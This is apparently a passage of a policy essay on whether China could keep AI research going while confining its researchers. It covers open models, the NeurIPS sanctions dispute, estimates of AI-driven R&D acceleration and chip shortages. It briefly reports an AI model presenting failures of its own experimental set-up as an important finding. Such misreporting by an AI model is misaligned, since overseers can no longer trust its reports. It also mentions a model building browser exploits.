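AI companies also have to win customers, so people outside them can judge their work. Saddam Hussein's atomic energy commissioners could hide their failure from him for years because nobody outside the programme saw its results, but a minister in Beijing can compare a Chinese model with its rivals on a phone. A sealed laboratory would keep this check if it still sold to the public, but would lose much of it if it served only the army.

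### Papers and open models as a way out

A paper lets a foreign employer judge a researcher it has never met. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, let outsiders judge a whole laboratory in a similar way. Outsiders can run the model themselves instead of relying on test results that the company may have chosen to flatter itself. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The result is alarming, but it also independently proves that Zhipu's engineers can build a capable model.

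Releasing an open model mainly helps the laboratory's reputation, while being named on the accompanying paper helps individual researchers. DeepSeek has published both models and papers, so applicants could see the quality of its work before they joined. The evidence that publishing helps recruitment is mostly testimony, and good pay and interesting work would attract many of the same people anyway.

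A state could let companies release their models but forbid them to name the people who built them. Customers and software developers would lose little, and foreign recruiters would find it harder to identify the staff. But former classmates would still know who was good, and ambitious graduates might prefer an employer that credited them publicly.

Releasing models openly also reduces what a state can protect by confining people. An engineer who leaves DeepSeek for California can legally download the model they helped build and keep working with it there. A travel ban can keep in China only the engineer's future work and whatever the company has not published, such as failed experiments.

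### The dispute over NeurIPS

Foreign institutions can also cut Chinese researchers off from international conferences. In March 2026 the California-based foundation that runs NeurIPS stopped accepting papers from institutions under American sanctions. These institutions included Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The Wire China reports that the government database cited in the rule listed dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. An engineer at one of these companies could have lost access to the field's best-known conference without any wrongdoing or any order from Beijing.

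Within days, senior researchers resigned in protest, and the China Computer Federation, a professional body, urged people to boycott the conference unless the rule changed (Caixin Global, 2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (2026), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced that it would stop funding travel to NeurIPS 2026 and stop recognising papers accepted there. It would spend the money on Chinese conferences, or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. Tang (2026) quotes the association's complaint that the rule "introduces political hegemony into academic exchanges".

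NeurIPS reversed its decision after four days. The organisers had good reason to give way, because about two fifths of authors at the previous conference worked in China. Here the threat to leave made the protest effective instead of replacing it. Some Chinese scientists still refused invitations to help oversee the conference's reviews.

The scientists had their government on their side, so the episode doesn't show that they could win a dispute against it. The association's measures could also work against the scientists. If official bodies stop counting NeurIPS papers towards promotion and stop paying for trips to the conference, many academics will submit their work elsewhere. That would make them less visible to foreign employers without the state banning anyone from travelling. A move to Chinese conferences would let researchers in Beijing and Hangzhou keep learning from one another,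 so it would probably do less damage than the isolation of Soviet scientists in the late 1930s.

### The case that a sealed laboratory could work

American companies provide the best evidence that AI research can do without publication. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind would hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. Neither company has had trouble recruiting. Many researchers will evidently give up public credit for money, computing power and the chance to work on the best models.

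But researchers at these companies can also resign. Any other laboratory will count a few years at OpenAI in their favor, even if they published nothing in that time. Scientists at Los Alamos similarly accepted secrecy, and most of the senior ones left when the war ended. The companies' success shows that researchers will put up with secrecy, but it is poor evidence that they would work as well if they could not leave.

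A confined team could also read everything the rest of the world publishes while publishing nothing itself. Isolation harms research partly because scientists who lose their foreign contacts are slow to learn which papers matter. Language models may shorten that delay. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists already use them widely to review the literature, and a sealed laboratory could do the same. But a confined team would have much less to read if all the leading laboratories stopped publishing.

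The most important argument that AI research can be sealed off is that, if AI systems can do much of the work, a government would need to confine only a few dozen people and could let thousands of others travel freely.

### How much research AI now does

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. Its main public evidence is an index of test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, or 1.4 times as fast when other developers' models are included. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

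Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in this assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour such a speed-up would need. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the methods. If training compute is growing no faster than before, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra assumes that labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods:

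progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so research that is two to three times faster needs about four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra doubts that the company could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

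Taken literally, a tenfold increase would let 50 researchers do as much work as 500 did before. The state could then keep those 50 comfortable and closely guarded, and losing the other 450 would hardly matter.

There are reasons to think the true figure is lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a slightly different formula, proposed by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

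progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If computing power is fixed, making progress 2.5 times as fast requires about 5.3 times as much labour. If computing power grows in step with labour, 2.5 times as much of each is enough. On this view, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but experiments use chips separately from training, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot settle the question either. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, had already warned that knowledge of this kind of automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

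A Chinese laboratory might also gain less from automation than Anthropic does, because its AI systems would be weaker. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot experiment, participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, so a sealed Chinese laboratory would have to rely on Chinese models, the best of which are some months behind.

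### The judgement that models lack

AI models look less capable in tests of complete research projects than in METR's estimate. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

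*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities, when a competent researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

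Two other tests looked at AI research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt to have models discover a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published but the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the published technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes agents that spent six days on the research questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the human authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents had trouble abandoning dead ends and judging what was worth publishing.

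These are small tests, and the weakness may not last. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared Epoch's best average score, 65 percent. A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82 percent. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models could design better political science studies than a leading scholar's published ones, though they mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention other analyses in which AI is already better than human experts at judging which experiments to run. If a state sealed its laboratories today, it might need hardly any of the people inside them in two years.

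For now, AI is better at engineering than at choosing problems and recognising a false result. It would therefore reduce the number of people a state had to keep, but those who remained would mainly do the work that is hardest to control by coercion. An official can tell whether an engineer has finished a piece of code much more easily than whether a senior researcher is keeping quiet about an experiment they think is pointless. Lev Landau did the calculations he was asked to do, but without enthusiasm, and the commissioners in Baghdad kept their doubts from Saddam.

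In Epoch's November test, the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so officials may not be able to rely on AI to check their researchers' judgement.

A researcher who directs hundreds of AI agents is also harder to replace than one who writes code alone. If 50 people did the work of 500, losing five would do as much damage as losing 50 did before. A staff of 50 would be easier to guard, but they could demand more, as the few nuclear scientists in Muammar Gaddafi's Libya did when they stopped turning up for work.

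### What scarce chips hide

If China confined its AI researchers and then fell behind, coercion might not be the cause. Chinese laboratories are also short of chips, which could hold them back even if their researchers were content and free to move. The shortage also limits how far China can replace people with AI agents, which need chips to run.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives some idea of the shortage. Epoch AI counted cooling units on satellite photographs of the site, in Inner Mongolia, to estimate how much power four of its buildings could supply to computers, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Three of the buildings were already running, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Together they equal about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with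 a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and say American export controls are limiting its growth.

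None of these figures shows how many chips a particular laboratory can use. Horinger probably serves many customers, and some Chinese companies have chips that don't appear in any official record. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

This uncertainty is large enough to hide a serious loss of talent. If a laboratory's computing power for experiments is as uncertain as Horinger's, with the highest estimate about four times the lowest, the formula Tadepalli uses implies that progress would be about 1.8 times as fast at the top of that range as at the bottom. A laboratory would have to lose about two thirds of its research labour to slow down that much. The formula is only a rough guess at how research works, but even if its exponents were quite wrong, an outsider could not tell from the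 quality of the next model that a tenth of the staff had left.

Chips also affect where people choose to work. A researcher in Beijing who cannot get enough computing time has a professional reason to move to California, and the talent studies would count that person the same way as someone who left because of censorship. Executives may not help separate the two causes. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations that January. A company head in China can safely blame American export controls for a disappointing model, but blaming Chinese travel controls would be much riskier.

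A fairer test would compare Chinese laboratories that have similar chips but different travel rules, or track how much capability one laboratory gets from each chip over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked alongside the leading American models in July 2026 despite China's chip shortage, which suggests that Chinese researchers were using their chips very well. If that efficiency fell at the companies whose staff need travel approval and held steady at the others, the travel controls would be a plausible cause. But the approval list is secret, so outsiders would have trouble sorting the companies into groups.

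More chips could hide the damage from losing researchers as easily as a chip shortage does. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site's computing power will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028. By Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory whose computing power grew in the same proportion could lose more than a third of its research labour without slowing its progress.
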